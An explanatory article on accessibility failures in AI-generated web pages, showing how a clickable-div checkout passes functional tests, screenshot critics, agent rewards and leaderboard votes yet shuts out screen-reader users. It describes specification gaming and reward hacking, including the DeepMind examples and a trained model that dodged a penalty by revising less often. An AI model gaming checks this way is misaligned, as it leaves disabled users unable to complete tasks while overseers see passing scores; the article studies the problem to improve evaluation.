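# Specification gaming that harms users the evaluator never sees

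## How a page can look finished and be unusable with a screen reader

Specification gaming occurs when a system meets the literal terms of a check or reward without achieving the purpose of that check or reward. AI agents that write and repair software can do this because developers use functional tests, screenshots, ratings and automated scans to train them and to decide whether to accept their work. The evaluator that carries out each check, whether a person, a program or a model, observes only part of what the software does. The software can therefore pass every check and still shut out its unseen users, the people who use it in ways that no check tests. The clearest case is a blind person using a web page through a screen reader, a program that turns the interface into speech or braille and which users usually operate by keyboard or touch gestures.

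Take the last step of an online shop's checkout. An agent has built a form with four fields and a control for paying, and the HTML comes to this:

```html
<input class="field" placeholder="Name on card">
<input class="field" placeholder="Card number">
<input class="field" placeholder="Expiry date">
<input class="field" placeholder="Security code">
<div class="pay-button" onclick="pay()">Pay £42.00</div>
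```

A `div` is a generic HTML container that developers use to group and style things, and it has no function of its own. Here the style sheet gives it a coloured background and rounded corners, and the `onclick` attribute attaches a click handler, a script that runs when the `div` is clicked. The placeholder is the grey text shown in an empty field until the user starts typing.

A sighted tester using a mouse finds nothing wrong with this page. The form looks tidy in a screenshot, the grey text identifies each field, and the payment goes through when the tester types in the card details and clicks Pay.

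A blind customer uses the same page with a screen reader and a keyboard. Pressing Tab moves the keyboard focus (the point on the page that receives keystrokes) to the first field, and the screen reader announces something like "Name on card, edit". Browsers use the placeholder when a field has no label, so the customer can fill in all four fields. The next press of Tab skips the Pay button, because a `div` is not in the Tab order, and lands on whatever comes after it, perhaps a link in the footer. If the customer goes back and reads the page line by line, the screen reader reads "Pay £42.00" as ordinary text, just as it reads the order total. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office's *WCAG 2.2 Success Criterion 4.1.2* describes the same effect in a form whose Confirm button is an image. The screen reader announces "Confirm" without telling the listener that it is a button.

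An experienced user who suspects that those words are a control may still be able to pay, because some screen readers can send a simulated click to the text under the reading cursor, and a double tap on a phone may do the same. But the page gives little reason to suspect this, and a customer who relies on the Tab key will conclude that the shop offers no way to pay.

### What the browser passes to the screen reader

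The two people get such different pages because they depend on different outputs of the browser. From the same HTML, the browser builds one structure that determines what it paints on the screen and another, the accessibility tree, that describes the page to assistive technology. Assistive technology is the software or hardware, such as a screen reader or voice control, that a disabled person uses to work with a computer. Pawar explains in *AI-Generated UI Is Inaccessible by Default* that each node in the tree has a role, a name, a state and a value. The role is the kind of thing it is, such as a button or a link. The accessible name is the text by which assistive technology identifies it. State covers conditions that can change, so if the Pay control stayed greyed out until the card number was complete, "disabled" would be a state. The value of a text field is what the customer has typed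 into it.

The checkout page is invented, but Microsoft's *Analyze keyboard support on forms* examines a similar case, a demonstration page with a donation form whose Donate button and preset amounts are all `div` elements with a click handler. Users can click them with a mouse but can't reach them with the Tab key. The browser's inspection tool lists them with the role "generic" and no name, despite the text between their tags, because a generic element doesn't take its name from its contents as a button does.

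The repair is short. With real labels and a native button, the card number field and the Pay control look like this:

```html
<label for="card">Card number</label>
<input id="card">
<button type="button" onclick="pay()">Pay £42.00</button>
```

Developers can also try to fix the `div` with ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of HTML attributes that change an element's description in the accessibility tree but not how the element looks or behaves. Adding `role="button"` identifies the `div` as a button in the tree, and the separate HTML attribute `tabindex="0"` puts it in the Tab order. The table compares the three versions, following Murg's step-by-step comparison in *The Gift You Do NOT Want*.

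| | Native `button` | `div` with a click handler | The same `div` with `role="button"` and `tabindex="0"` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse click | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Role in the tree | button | generic | button |
| Accessible name | "Pay £42.00" | none | "Pay £42.00" |
| Tab reaches it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enter or Space, once focused | Pays | Cannot receive focus | Nothing happens |
| Typical announcement | "Pay £42.00, button" | "Pay £42.00", as plain text | "Pay £42.00, button" |

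With the same styling, all three look alike on screen. The right-hand column matters to anyone who designs checks because the tree is correct there but the keyboard still does nothing. According to New Zealand Government guidance, a role changes only what the tree exposes, and developers have to script the matching behaviour themselves. This control needs one script for Enter and another for Space. Murg found that even with both scripts, the imitation button fires if the user presses Space on another element and focus moves to the imitation before the key is released. A native button doesn't fire in this case, but an imitation Pay button could trigger an unintended payment.

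ARIA can also hide an element and everything inside it from assistive technology, through the attribute `aria-hidden="true"`, without changing what appears on the screen, according to Deque University's *ARIA hidden element must not be focusable or contain focusable elements*.

Clickable `div` elements are common in both human and machine work, though the evidence on how common they are comes from practitioners' impressions rather than counts from a sample. Hickling, an accessibility auditor, estimated in a 2020 message to a mailing list on web standards that about half of the sites he audited had buttons built this way, and that they often stopped people who cannot use a mouse from buying anything. Pawar tried several general-purpose AI coding tools over two months and found clickable `div` elements in place of buttons or links in the vast majority of interactive components. A typical 29-line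 navigation sidebar had ten distinct accessibility failures. Pawar adds that some recent models do better, and that one specialised tool, Vercel's v0, builds pages from components that already have the right roles and keyboard behaviour.

### The standard, and what a checker does with it

The checkout page breaks the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for accessible web content, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, the current version, 2.2, has 13 guidelines under four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline has testable success criteria, which determine whether a page conforms. There are 86 criteria by the count in Level Access' *WCAG 2.2 AA*, at three levels, A, AA and AAA, and a page that meets one level must also meet those below it. Disability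 law in the US and the EU refers to WCAG. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives American state and local governments until April 2027 or April 2028, depending mainly on population, to meet version 2.1 at level AA. The European standard behind the EU's two main accessibility laws also uses version 2.1, but an edition based on 2.2 is due to take legal effect on 16 December 2026, according to Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026).

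The Pay control fails two criteria at level A, the lowest level. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value (Level A)*, criterion 4.1.2 requires that software be able to determine the name and role of every interface component, and W3C's *F59* lists a `div` scripted into a control without a role as a standard way of failing it. The control also fails criterion 2.1.1, Keyboard, because users cannot operate it with a keyboard. The fields fail a third level A criterion, 3.3.2, which requires labels or instructions that stay visible.

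An automated checker may report none of this. Checkers such as axe-core and WAVE use fixed rules to scan a page for violations they can detect without human judgement. The source code of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, contains a copy of axe-core's rule for form labels. The rule applies to the `input` and `textarea` elements on the page. A field passes if it meets at least one of seven conditions, such as having a proper label, an ARIA name, a title or a non-empty placeholder, and neither of two disqualifying conditions, such as having a hidden label. All four checkout fields have a placeholder, so all four pass.

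That result is defensible because the rule concerns only the accessible name, which a placeholder supplies. Accessibility Insights' *Form controls must have accessible names*, a help page for a testing tool with the same rule, rates a placeholder "good", an ARIA name "better" and a real label "best", but all three pass. W3C's *Form field has non-empty accessible name*, a published test rule, also passes a search box that has only a placeholder, but notes that criterion 3.3.2 still requires a visible label that does not disappear when the user starts to type.

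Automated checks miss the Pay control for a different reason: it is a `div`, and a rule that selects input fields never selects a `div`. Microsoft says of its donation form that automatic tools such as the one built into its browser have nothing to test because they do not recognise `div` elements as form controls. A scan of the checkout page can therefore report no violations even though the page fails three criteria. Illinois DoIT's *Why Automated Accessibility Testing Isn't Enough* shows a similar case, a "button" made from an image that passes most automated checks but violates five criteria.

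Some checkers can find these faults. PowerMapper's *JavaScript control with no ARIA role Accessibility Checkpoint* describes a rule aimed at scripted `div` elements, whose detection the company improved in August 2026, and AccessLint's *Form elements should not use placeholder attribute as the only accessible name* describes one that covers the checkout's fields. The same page can therefore pass one checker and fail another, and checkers in general detect only some of the barriers on real pages. Under W3C's rule for form fields, a failed outcome means that the page does not satisfy the criterion, while a passed outcome means that the criterion needs further testing. An acceptance rule that treats "no violations found" as "accessible" ignores the need for that further testing.

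### Specification gaming, and who bears the cost

This kind of gap is called specification gaming, a term from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind gave the best-known early account in *Specification gaming* (2020). They defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and had by then collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race.

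In a third example, a human evaluator judged from a camera view whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it looked like a successful grasp.

Krakovna and colleagues traced many such cases to assumptions built into the task, often "details that simply never occurred to the designer". They also expected the problem to grow as learners become more capable, since a stronger learner can find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used two scores in its small simulated environments. The agent received a reward, but it could not observe a separate performance measure of what the designers really wanted. For the checkout page, the reward might be a successful mouse click on Pay, and the performance measure would be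 whether customers can pay.

In the Lego and boat examples, anybody watching could see that something had gone wrong. The grasping hand is closer to the checkout page because the evaluator's view was itself the weak point, but a second camera would have revealed the mistake to the evaluator. On the checkout page, the button really does work every time the sighted tester uses it. The harm falls entirely on customers who use the page in a way the tester does not, such as with a screen reader, so more testing of the same kind would not reveal it. These customers cannot pay whether the agent that wrote the page was exploiting the check or repeating a habit from other people's code, and it takes separate evidence to tell which.

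Some sighted customers are in the same position. The accessibility statement that Britain's Government Digital Service publishes for GOV.UK, last reviewed in January 2026, covers keyboard-only use, speech recognition, zoom of up to 400%, and altered colours and contrast, as well as screen readers. A person with a tremor who uses only the keyboard can see the Pay button but cannot get to it, and has no screen reader to send it a simulated click. Someone who uses voice control would say "click Pay", which works on a native button because the button has a name. With the `div`, the command may not match anything, and the user then has to steer the pointer across the screen by voice.

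The placeholder fields worked tolerably well for the screen-reader user, but they are hardest on people with low vision or poor memory. Placeholder text is often faint, and it disappears at the first keystroke. Suppose a customer has magnified the page until only one or two fields fit on the screen. If she goes back to check a number, she sees digits in a box with no visible label.

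## What functional tests, screenshots and human raters can see

A fault in a web page can change an evaluator's verdict only if it affects something the evaluator receives. Anyone designing a check, or deciding how far to trust one, can therefore start by listing its inputs. The possible inputs are the pixels on the screen, the page's response to mouse and keyboard, its code, its accessibility tree, and the speech or braille from a screen reader. Most evaluators receive only two or three of these five.

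| Evaluator | What reaches it | Faults that cannot change its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Functional test script | Elements and text in the page code; response to scripted clicks and typing | Faint text, missing names and roles, controls that the Tab key skips |
| Screenshot critic (a model that scores pictures of the page) | Pixels, sometimes also the code | From pixels alone: missing names, roles and text alternatives, anything about keyboard use, buttons that do nothing |
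| Interface agent (a model that operates the page) | Pixels, a list of elements, response to simulated clicks and typing | Missing names and roles, controls that the Tab key skips |
| Sighted person with a mouse | Pixels, response to clicks and typing, the code if they open it | Missing names and roles, controls that the Tab key skips |
| Sighted person with only a keyboard | Pixels, response to keys | Missing names, roles and text alternatives |
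| Automated checker | Page code, computed styles, often the contents of the accessibility tree | Faults that no rule describes, and faults in parts of the site that the scan never opens |
| Blind person with a screen reader | Speech or braille, response to keys or touch gestures | Faint text, cluttered layout, an invisible focus outline |

These are the usual set-ups, and a small change to one can let it detect a fault it would otherwise miss. A test script that finds the checkout page's Pay control by its CSS class will click the `div` and pass, but a script that searches the page for an element with the role "button" and the name "Pay £42.00" will find nothing and fail.

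A blind tester using a screen reader can't tell that text is too pale, so a project that relied only on screen-reader users would still miss this problem for people with low vision.

### Ninety working websites, none without violations

*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared functional tests and accessibility checkers on the same 90 websites. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI model, without inspecting much of the code. The researchers asked for three kinds of site: a course catalogue, a meal planner full of forms, and a travel journal with interactive charts. Three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode) built them with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max). The prompts listed the features, and the agents decided how to implement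 them.

For every site, a model wrote a script that worked through a fixed list of tasks in a browser, such as creating a recipe and adding it to the weekly plan. The functional score is the percentage of test cases that passed. The script also paused at checkpoints, where three automated accessibility checkers (axe-core, IBM's Equal Access checker and QualWeb) scanned the page as it was at that point. The functional and accessibility results therefore cover the same steps, including forms and panels that a scan of the home page would miss.

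Eighty of the 90 sites got a perfect functional score, and the mean was 97.83 out of 100. All 90 had accessibility violations. The average site had 80.43 elements in violation (range 2 to 425) and broke 3.61 WCAG criteria.

The automated tests measured functionality accurately. Two students checked nine of the sites by hand, with a third reviewer settling disagreements, and their results matched the automated ones on 126 of 129 test cases. But Huq and colleagues found no association between functional correctness and accessibility.

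All 90 sites failed the colour contrast criterion, which at level AA requires a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. An average of 62.71 elements per site failed it, more than three quarters of all elements with violations. The faint text was mostly secondary text, such as table headers, labels, helper text and navigation tabs. Huq and colleagues suspect that one poor colour choice, reused throughout a site's styles, often causes many of the failures.

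Low contrast is the only widespread fault here that is fully visible to anyone looking at the page. But functional tests don't compare colours, and a reviewer with good eyesight can usually read pale grey text, so the fault can be visible to an evaluator without affecting the evaluation.

The agents took an average of 78.79 actions per run, 38.30 of them in the final verification phase, but no baseline run included a check aimed at accessibility. The researchers could read summaries of the model's reasoning for 81 of the runs, and 39 of these mentioned accessibility at least once, most often accessible names, ARIA, page structure, text alternatives or keyboard access. The number of mentions had no significant association with the accessibility score. Someone reviewing an agent's log should look for the command that ran a check and its output, because a remark about accessible names is weak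 evidence that the names exist.

The choice of model affected the study's accessibility score, with Claude Sonnet 5 averaging 92.85 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77. The choice of agent and the amount of reasoning made no detectable difference.

That score needs some care. It is

100 × (1 − (*VP* + *CB*) / 2),

where *VP* is the share of the site's elements in violation and *CB* is the share of the criteria covered by the checkers that the site violates. The mean over the 90 sites was 88.33, which sounds like a good mark. But the formula gives every element the same weight. On a site with 200 elements, an unnamed Pay button costs a quarter of a point through *VP*, exactly as much as a pale date in a table, plus whatever one more violated criterion adds through *CB*.

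### Blind testers and automated counts disagree about the worst site

Huq and colleagues also recruited three blind testers through a mailing list for blind and visually impaired professionals. Each tester did the same tasks on one site of each kind and then confirmed which problems they had encountered.

| Site | Elements in violation (checkers) | Criteria violated (checkers) | Issues, tester 1 | Issues, tester 2 | Issues, tester 3 |
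|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The travel journal has the most elements in violation and the catalogue has the fewest. But all three testers found the most issues in the meal planner, and none found more in the travel journal than in the catalogue. Counting violated criteria instead doesn't match the testers' results either, because it ranks the catalogue worst.

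Contrast errors probably explain part of the disagreement. The study doesn't break these three sites down by criterion, but contrast errors dominated the element counts overall, and they don't affect a screen-reader user. Users of the meal planner also have much more to do, since they have to fill in a long form, operate a calendar and tick off a shopping list. All 30 of the study's planner sites broke criterion 4.1.2, as the Pay control does. Confirmed issues and element counts also measure different things, since one issue may involve a dozen elements, or something that no checker has a rule for.

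Three sites are too few to establish how closely the two measures agree in general, but they show that the page giving blind people the most trouble can rank in the middle by violation count. The researchers drew these sites from the top quarter by accessibility score. The planner they tested had 15 elements in violation, while the average planner had 144.53.

### What happened when agents got accessibility instructions

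In the second half of the study, Huq and colleagues gave the agents a Skill, a file of instructions in the workspace that an agent can call on when a task matches the file's description. They took two popular Skills from GitHub and edited them so that the agents would use them without being asked. One was an accessibility audit covering many criteria, and the other dealt only with contrast and came with three checking scripts. The agents rebuilt 24 of the sites with each Skill.

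| Mean over 24 matched sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements failing contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional correctness | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Runs that checked accessibility | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

The general Skill raised the accessibility score in 19 of the 24 pairs and lowered it in five. No site became free of violations under either Skill. Some repairs created barriers. Agents wrote fuller ARIA labels that no longer matched the words on the screen, which can cause problems for people who use voice control.

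The blind testers tried the general-Skill version of the same three sites. Across the nine pairings of tester and site, they found fewer issues in five, the same number in three and more in one. On the planner, their counts went from 10, 7 and 5 to 9, 5 and 6. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since the same people used both versions.

The contrast Skill did as well on the accessibility score as the general Skill, though 157 of the 166 accessibility checks in its runs were contrast scripts. A team that watched only this score could improve it considerably with work that would help people with low vision but that a blind user would never notice.

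With the general Skill, functional correctness fell by 19.01 points on average, and on the meal planner it fell from 93.06 to 62.50. Huq and colleagues don't trace the losses to particular edits, so it is unclear whether the accessibility repairs broke the features or the longer task distracted the agents from those features. Either way, anyone choosing between the two versions on functional tests alone would usually pick the less accessible one. A reward built on the same tests would teach an agent to leave accessibility alone, at least until it could make the repairs without breaking anything.

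The study is limited to three projects, all built with the same front-end tools. Its accessibility scores depend entirely on automated checkers. All three testers were blind, so the study offers no direct evidence from people with low vision, people who use voice control or sighted people who use only a keyboard. Scores also vary considerably by chance. When the researchers repeated a configuration, the best and worst of three runs differed by 6.60 points on average, more than the 4.07-point gain from the general Skill. That gain is statistically significant over 24 pairs, but any one pair is weak evidence. The two Skills tested were popular ones rather than the best possible.

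### Rewards computed from rendered pages

The agents in that study were already trained. Evaluators matter more during training because the score determines which behaviors the model learns. Several research groups now compute the reward from the finished page as a browser displays it.

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, as a critic. The critic receives the user's request, the generated code and three full-page screenshots, taken when the page has loaded, one second later and two seconds later. It scores the page on its match to the request, its layout, its typography and colours, and, where the request calls for actions, whether the interaction works. The reward is this score multiplied by a factor that shrinks for very long answers. If any screenshot is invalid, the reward is zero.

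Nobody clicks on anything in this procedure, so three screenshots can show an animation running but not what the Pay button does. The critic could learn more from the code, which contains `<div onclick="pay()">`. But the published scoring criteria don't mention names, roles or keyboard use, so the critic has no instruction to mark the `div` down.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent specification gaming. They gave invalid screenshots zero reward, so the model couldn't collect points for code that doesn't display. They also tried penalising revisions that scored worse than the previous version, but the model avoided the penalty by revising less often. They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it beats the best score so far. These safeguards make the score harder to cheat without expanding what it measures.

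*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) added an agent that does click. Its reward weights a vision score at 0.6, the agent's results at 0.3 and simple measures of the code at 0.1, with small bonuses and penalties. The vision score runs from 0 to 5, with up to two points for visual design, up to two for the visible presence of components such as buttons, forms and charts, and up to one for overall polish. The description of the top design band includes shadows, gradients and animations.

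The agent's part works as follows:

1. A script lists the page's form fields, buttons and links, along with any other element that has an `onclick` attribute or shows the hand-shaped pointer.
2. The script draws a numbered box around each listed element on a screenshot.
3. A vision model looks at the screenshot and the list, and proposes actions such as filling in field 0 or clicking element 2.
4. The program carries out the actions. An action succeeds if the expected text appears or the page's elements change, and fails if there is an error or nothing visible happens.
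5. The score is the number of successful actions divided by the number attempted.

The checkout page from the previous section would score well here. The Pay `div` is on the list because it has an `onclick` attribute. The agent fills in the four fields and clicks the `div`, the page changes to a confirmation, and the action counts as a success. A native button would get the same agent score, and the same vision score if the styling matched, so this reward provides no training signal for distinguishing the two.

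The next table applies this reasoning to the eight faults that Huq and colleagues found on the most sites. The last two columns are inferred from the published descriptions of the rewards, and neither team tested these inferences.

| Fault (WCAG criterion) | Sites, of 90 | Shows in a screenshot? | Shows when the WebUIProof agent clicks and types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low text contrast (1.4.3) | 90 | Yes | No |
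| Missing or wrong name, role or state (4.1.2) | 58 | No | No |
| Structure missing from the code, such as a label not tied to its field (1.3.1) | 37 | No | No |
| Accessible name differs from the visible label (2.5.3) | 36 | No | No |
| Page language not declared (3.1.1) | 29 | No | No |
| Part of the page does not work by keyboard (2.1.1) | 22 | No | No, as it never navigates with the Tab key |
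| Image or chart without a text alternative (1.1.1) | 21 | No | No |
| Controls too small or too close together (2.5.8) | 13 | Yes | No, as the list leaves out very small elements |

Only two of the eight show in a screenshot, and even those may not lower the model's score. Both vision rubrics give credit for colours that go well together, and a tasteful palette of pale greys can earn that credit even when much of the text fails the contrast criterion.

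These rewards improve the qualities they measure. Tsai and colleagues raised one 14-billion-parameter model's score from 26.08% to 41.80% on their own interaction tests of ordinary websites. They also found that qualities the reward left out suffered. Training on the vision score alone produced attractive pages that worked badly, and training on the agent's results alone produced working pages that looked bare.

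A related experiment shows that one aspect of quality can decline even when the judge receives evidence of the decline. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model mostly on browser games. An agent played each game, and a judge scored the session from screenshots and records of the actions. On a separate benchmark, the functionality score rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but the appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The model had learned to simplify its designs, and the judge overlooked the decline because the games worked better. Wang and colleagues fixed this by penalizing any page that looked clearly worse than a reference page, which raised the appearance score to 82.3.

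They could make that repair because the benchmark scored appearance separately. None of these three projects reports a comparable score for accessibility, so nobody can tell from their results whether training made the pages easier or harder to use with a screen reader.

### What voters on public leaderboards see

People also judge generated websites directly on public leaderboards that rank models by votes. The largest belongs to Arena, formerly LMArena, which opened WebDev Arena in December 2024 and later replaced it with Code Arena. A visitor types a request, two models with hidden names each build a site, and the visitor votes for the better one. Arena says it then uses a statistical model to turn the wins and losses into a score for each AI model. By 19 June 2026, Arena had counted 391,241 votes on 90 models.

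Willison's *WebDev Arena* reproduces the original voting screen, which runs the two sites side by side in frames. Code Arena voters can try a live preview and view the source code. According to Arena's help page, the voting buttons appear only after the voter has previewed both sites, but the page doesn't list any requirement to open the code or use the keyboard. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* lists what voters assess: functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, and design, taste and aesthetics. The list doesn't include accessibility, and usability there means that the app is "clear, responsive, and intuitive".

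Some voters may be blind, and they would notice the missing Pay button at once. But the published information that LMArena stores with each vote (model version, latency and environment) doesn't include the voter's assistive technology, so leaderboard readers can't separate out blind voters' votes.

Votes are also based on short visits. *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a paper on predicting these preferences, used 6,858 Code Arena comparisons. For quality, the researchers kept only those in which the voter had spent one to ten minutes with the sites. That is long enough to try the main features with a mouse, but probably too short for most people to go through both sites again with the Tab key.

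The instructions to the models had the same emphasis. Arena's published system prompt for WebDev Arena, which every competing model received, asked for a consistent colour palette and comfortable spacing but didn't mention accessibility. It told the models to use an empty grey `div` wherever a placeholder image was needed, and screen readers skip empty `div`s. Tsai and colleagues used a very similar prompt for their ordinary websites, including the instruction about the grey `div`.

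Other human ratings have similar gaps. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) collected more than 4,000 expert comparisons of the visual excellence of 300 generated sites. *WebCoderBench* (2026) counts accessibility, including keyboard navigation and text descriptions, but weights its measures using a questionnaire about which qualities people care about most, so the weight of accessibility depends on who responds.

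Researchers also use human preferences to validate their automated judges, so what voters can perceive matters beyond the leaderboards. Li and colleagues defend their evaluation by citing a benchmark whose automated judges agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time and whose rankings closely tracked WebDev Arena's. *WebCraftBench* (2026) reports that its automated scores matched human voters' choices in 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3%. These figures are good evidence that a program can stand in for the voters, but not that either would catch the problem on the checkout page, where a sighted voter and a screenshot critic would agree that the Pay button looks fine.

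A leaderboard based on accessibility scans ranks models differently from LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard*. ServiceNow, a business software company, and the GAAD Foundation, an accessibility charity, run AIMAC, the AI Model Accessibility Checker. According to ServiceNow, it sends models ordinary requests that don't mention accessibility and analyses the HTML they return. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Pro ranks first, other OpenAI models rank second to fourth, and no model from Anthropic or Google is in the top nine. On the *WebDev Leaderboard* of 9 January 2026, Anthropic models ranked first and third, and Google models ranked fourth and fifth.

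The two lists cover different sets of models and different requests, so the contrast is only suggestive. Neither list shows which company's models write more accessible pages. In Huq and colleagues' tests of newer models, OpenAI's came last of the four and Anthropic's first.

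## What usage data and average scores can reveal about a small group

Blind customers start using the checkout page as soon as it goes live, and the shop loses a sale whenever one of them gives up at the Pay button. The managers probably won't notice, even though online shops keep detailed records of visits and sales. The records don't show which visitors use a screen reader, and the lost sales are too few to stand out in the total.

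### Why websites can't identify screen-reader users

With each request, a browser sends the website a user agent string, a short text giving details such as the browser's version and the operating system. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *Analytics Tools Can't Track Screen Readers* (2021) explains that browsers don't mention screen readers in this string, and that most screen readers run as separate programs. Analytics tools therefore can't sort visits by screen-reader use. If a blind customer abandons a full basket because the checkout doesn't work with their screen reader, an online shop can't distinguish them from a customer who changed their mind.

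This gap in usage data is partly deliberate. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026) advises designers of browser features not to let websites detect assistive technology. A site that could detect it might refuse or restrict service, and the information might reach people who wish the user harm. The Accessibility Object Model, a proposed programming interface, once included events that revealed the use of assistive technology, but its designers replaced them with simulated page events that don't.

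This is non-binding advice from W3C's architecture group. Apple took a different approach in 2019, according to *On Screen Reader Detection*, Roselli's running account of the debate. The company added "accessibility events" to the iPhone, switched on by default, and the settings screen warned that they might reveal whether assistive technology was active.

Websites may also be able to identify some users indirectly. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of login methods for screen-reader users, notes that many of them install browser extensions to make pages easier to use, and that a site may recognise those extensions through fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its combination of traits. The study treats this as a first step for attackers. Detecting extensions would also be a poor basis for statistics, because it would miss screen-reader users who don't have them.

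Unlike websites, iOS and Android apps can check whether a screen reader is running, so a company with both an app and a website could measure this group in its app. Many of its blind customers may already use the app. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from summer 2026, 54.8% of respondents were more likely to use an app than a website for tasks such as banking or shopping. But figures from an app can't reveal a fault that exists only on the website.

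### The dispute over detection

The National Federation of the Blind's *Access Technology Detection as an App Permission*, by staff member Karl Belanger, gives arguments for and against letting apps detect access technology. Detection allows better service. Zoom, for example, sends announcements directly to the screen reader when somebody joins or leaves a meeting. Detection also produces the evidence the shop lacks, because if screen-reader users abandon a task at one step far more often than other people, the developers know where to look. Appt's *Gather your own accessibility data*, a guide for app developers, describes a client whose app recorded no screen-reader use at first. After a few months, the number had reached several hundred.

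Another argument concerns fairness. Companies choose between designs by running experiments, and people the experiments can't distinguish from other users have little influence on the choice.

The case against detecting screen readers rests partly on how companies have used it. Belanger recalls that Amazon's mobile app hid its new Alexa button whenever VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, was running, and gave no sign that anything was missing. In 2020 Facebook hid its avatar designer from VoiceOver users in the same way. On the web, a company could send screen reader users to a reduced version of its site or to a page with a phone number. Roselli argues that organisations with two versions of a site put their resources into the main one and let the other deteriorate.

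Usage counts can mislead too. If blind people can't use a site, few of them will appear in its statistics, and managers may cite the low number as a reason not to fix it. Belanger adds that a company might see screen-reader users drop out at one step and conclude that they weren't interested in the product.

Detecting screen readers also raises privacy concerns. Zehe, a blind engineer who worked on accessibility at the browser maker Mozilla, wrote in 2014 that the web was the one place where blind people could go relatively unnoticed, without a white cane or guide dog revealing their disability. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility gives the hypothetical example of an employer whose application site uses detection to turn down candidates who might need accommodations. Separately, Groves objects in *"Should we detect screen readers?" is the wrong question* that detection would miss most disabled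 people, since far more have low vision, hearing loss, or motor or cognitive impairments than are blind.

Most screen-reader users who answered WebAIM's surveys would accept screen-reader detection, though support has fallen. In 2014, 78.4% were very or somewhat comfortable with it. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #8 Results* reported 62.5% in 2019, or 72.9% if detection led to better access. About one in eight respondents in 2019 had no disability, and they were less favourable, so support among disabled users was somewhat higher. WebAIM didn't control the sample. Zehe thought the 2014 respondents had too little context to understand what they were agreeing to, and pointed out that almost 30% of them seldom or never used text-only versions of sites. In 2019, 45.4% seldom or never used text-only or screen-reader versions.

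As a compromise, Belanger proposes a permission prompt like those for location and microphone access. W3C's guidance has moved away from this idea. In the 2020 wording that Roselli quotes, W3C objected to detection "without the user's consent", but the 2026 wording has no exception for consent. W3C also warns that people often lack the information to answer permission prompts well, and Zehe makes much the same complaint.

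The two sides are arguing about different uses of the information. Most of the documented harm comes from changing what a screen-reader user gets, whereas measuring whether people can finish a purchase requires only a sample who have agreed to take part. By a standard sample-size calculation, a few hundred people can be enough.

### What an A/B test would detect

In an A/B test, a company randomly sends each visitor to one of two versions of a page and compares the results. Shops usually measure the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy something. Suppose a shop's old checkout has a native Pay button and a conversion rate of 5%. One visitor in a hundred uses a screen reader, and these visitors buy as often as everyone else. Assume the new checkout, which has the `div`, shuts all of them out. Its conversion rate is then 0.99 × 5% = 4.95%.

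The number of visitors needed in each arm of the test (each version's group) is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two conversion rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, meaning that the shop accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 0.05 and 0.0495, the bracket comes to about 0.0945 and the squared difference to 0.00000025, so each arm needs just under 3 million visitors.

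A test with 100,000 visitors per arm would be nearly useless for this purpose. The shop would expect 5,000 sales from the old page and 4,950 from the new one, a difference of 50, but chance alone typically moves that difference by almost 100. The probability of a significant result in the right direction is about 7%.

Now suppose the new page also has a clearer layout, which raises everyone else's purchase rate by 2%, from 5% to 5.1%. The overall rate becomes 0.99 × 5.1% ≈ 5.05%, so the page that excludes every blind customer wins the test. More visitors would only make the shop more certain, correctly, that the new page sells more. If a share *s* of customers is shut out, a relative gain of *s*/(1 − *s*) among the others cancels the loss. For a group of 1%, that is just over 1%.

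| What the shop compares | Old page | New page | Visitors needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visitors; 1% shut out | 5.00% | 4.95% | About 3.0 million |
| All visitors; 1% shut out, the rest buy 2% more often | 5.00% | 5.05% | About 3.1 million, to confirm an *increase* |
| Screen-reader users only | 5.00% | 0% | About 15,000, of whom 150 use screen readers |
| Screen-reader users only, if one in ten agrees to take part | 5.00% | 0% | About 150,000, of whom 150 take part |

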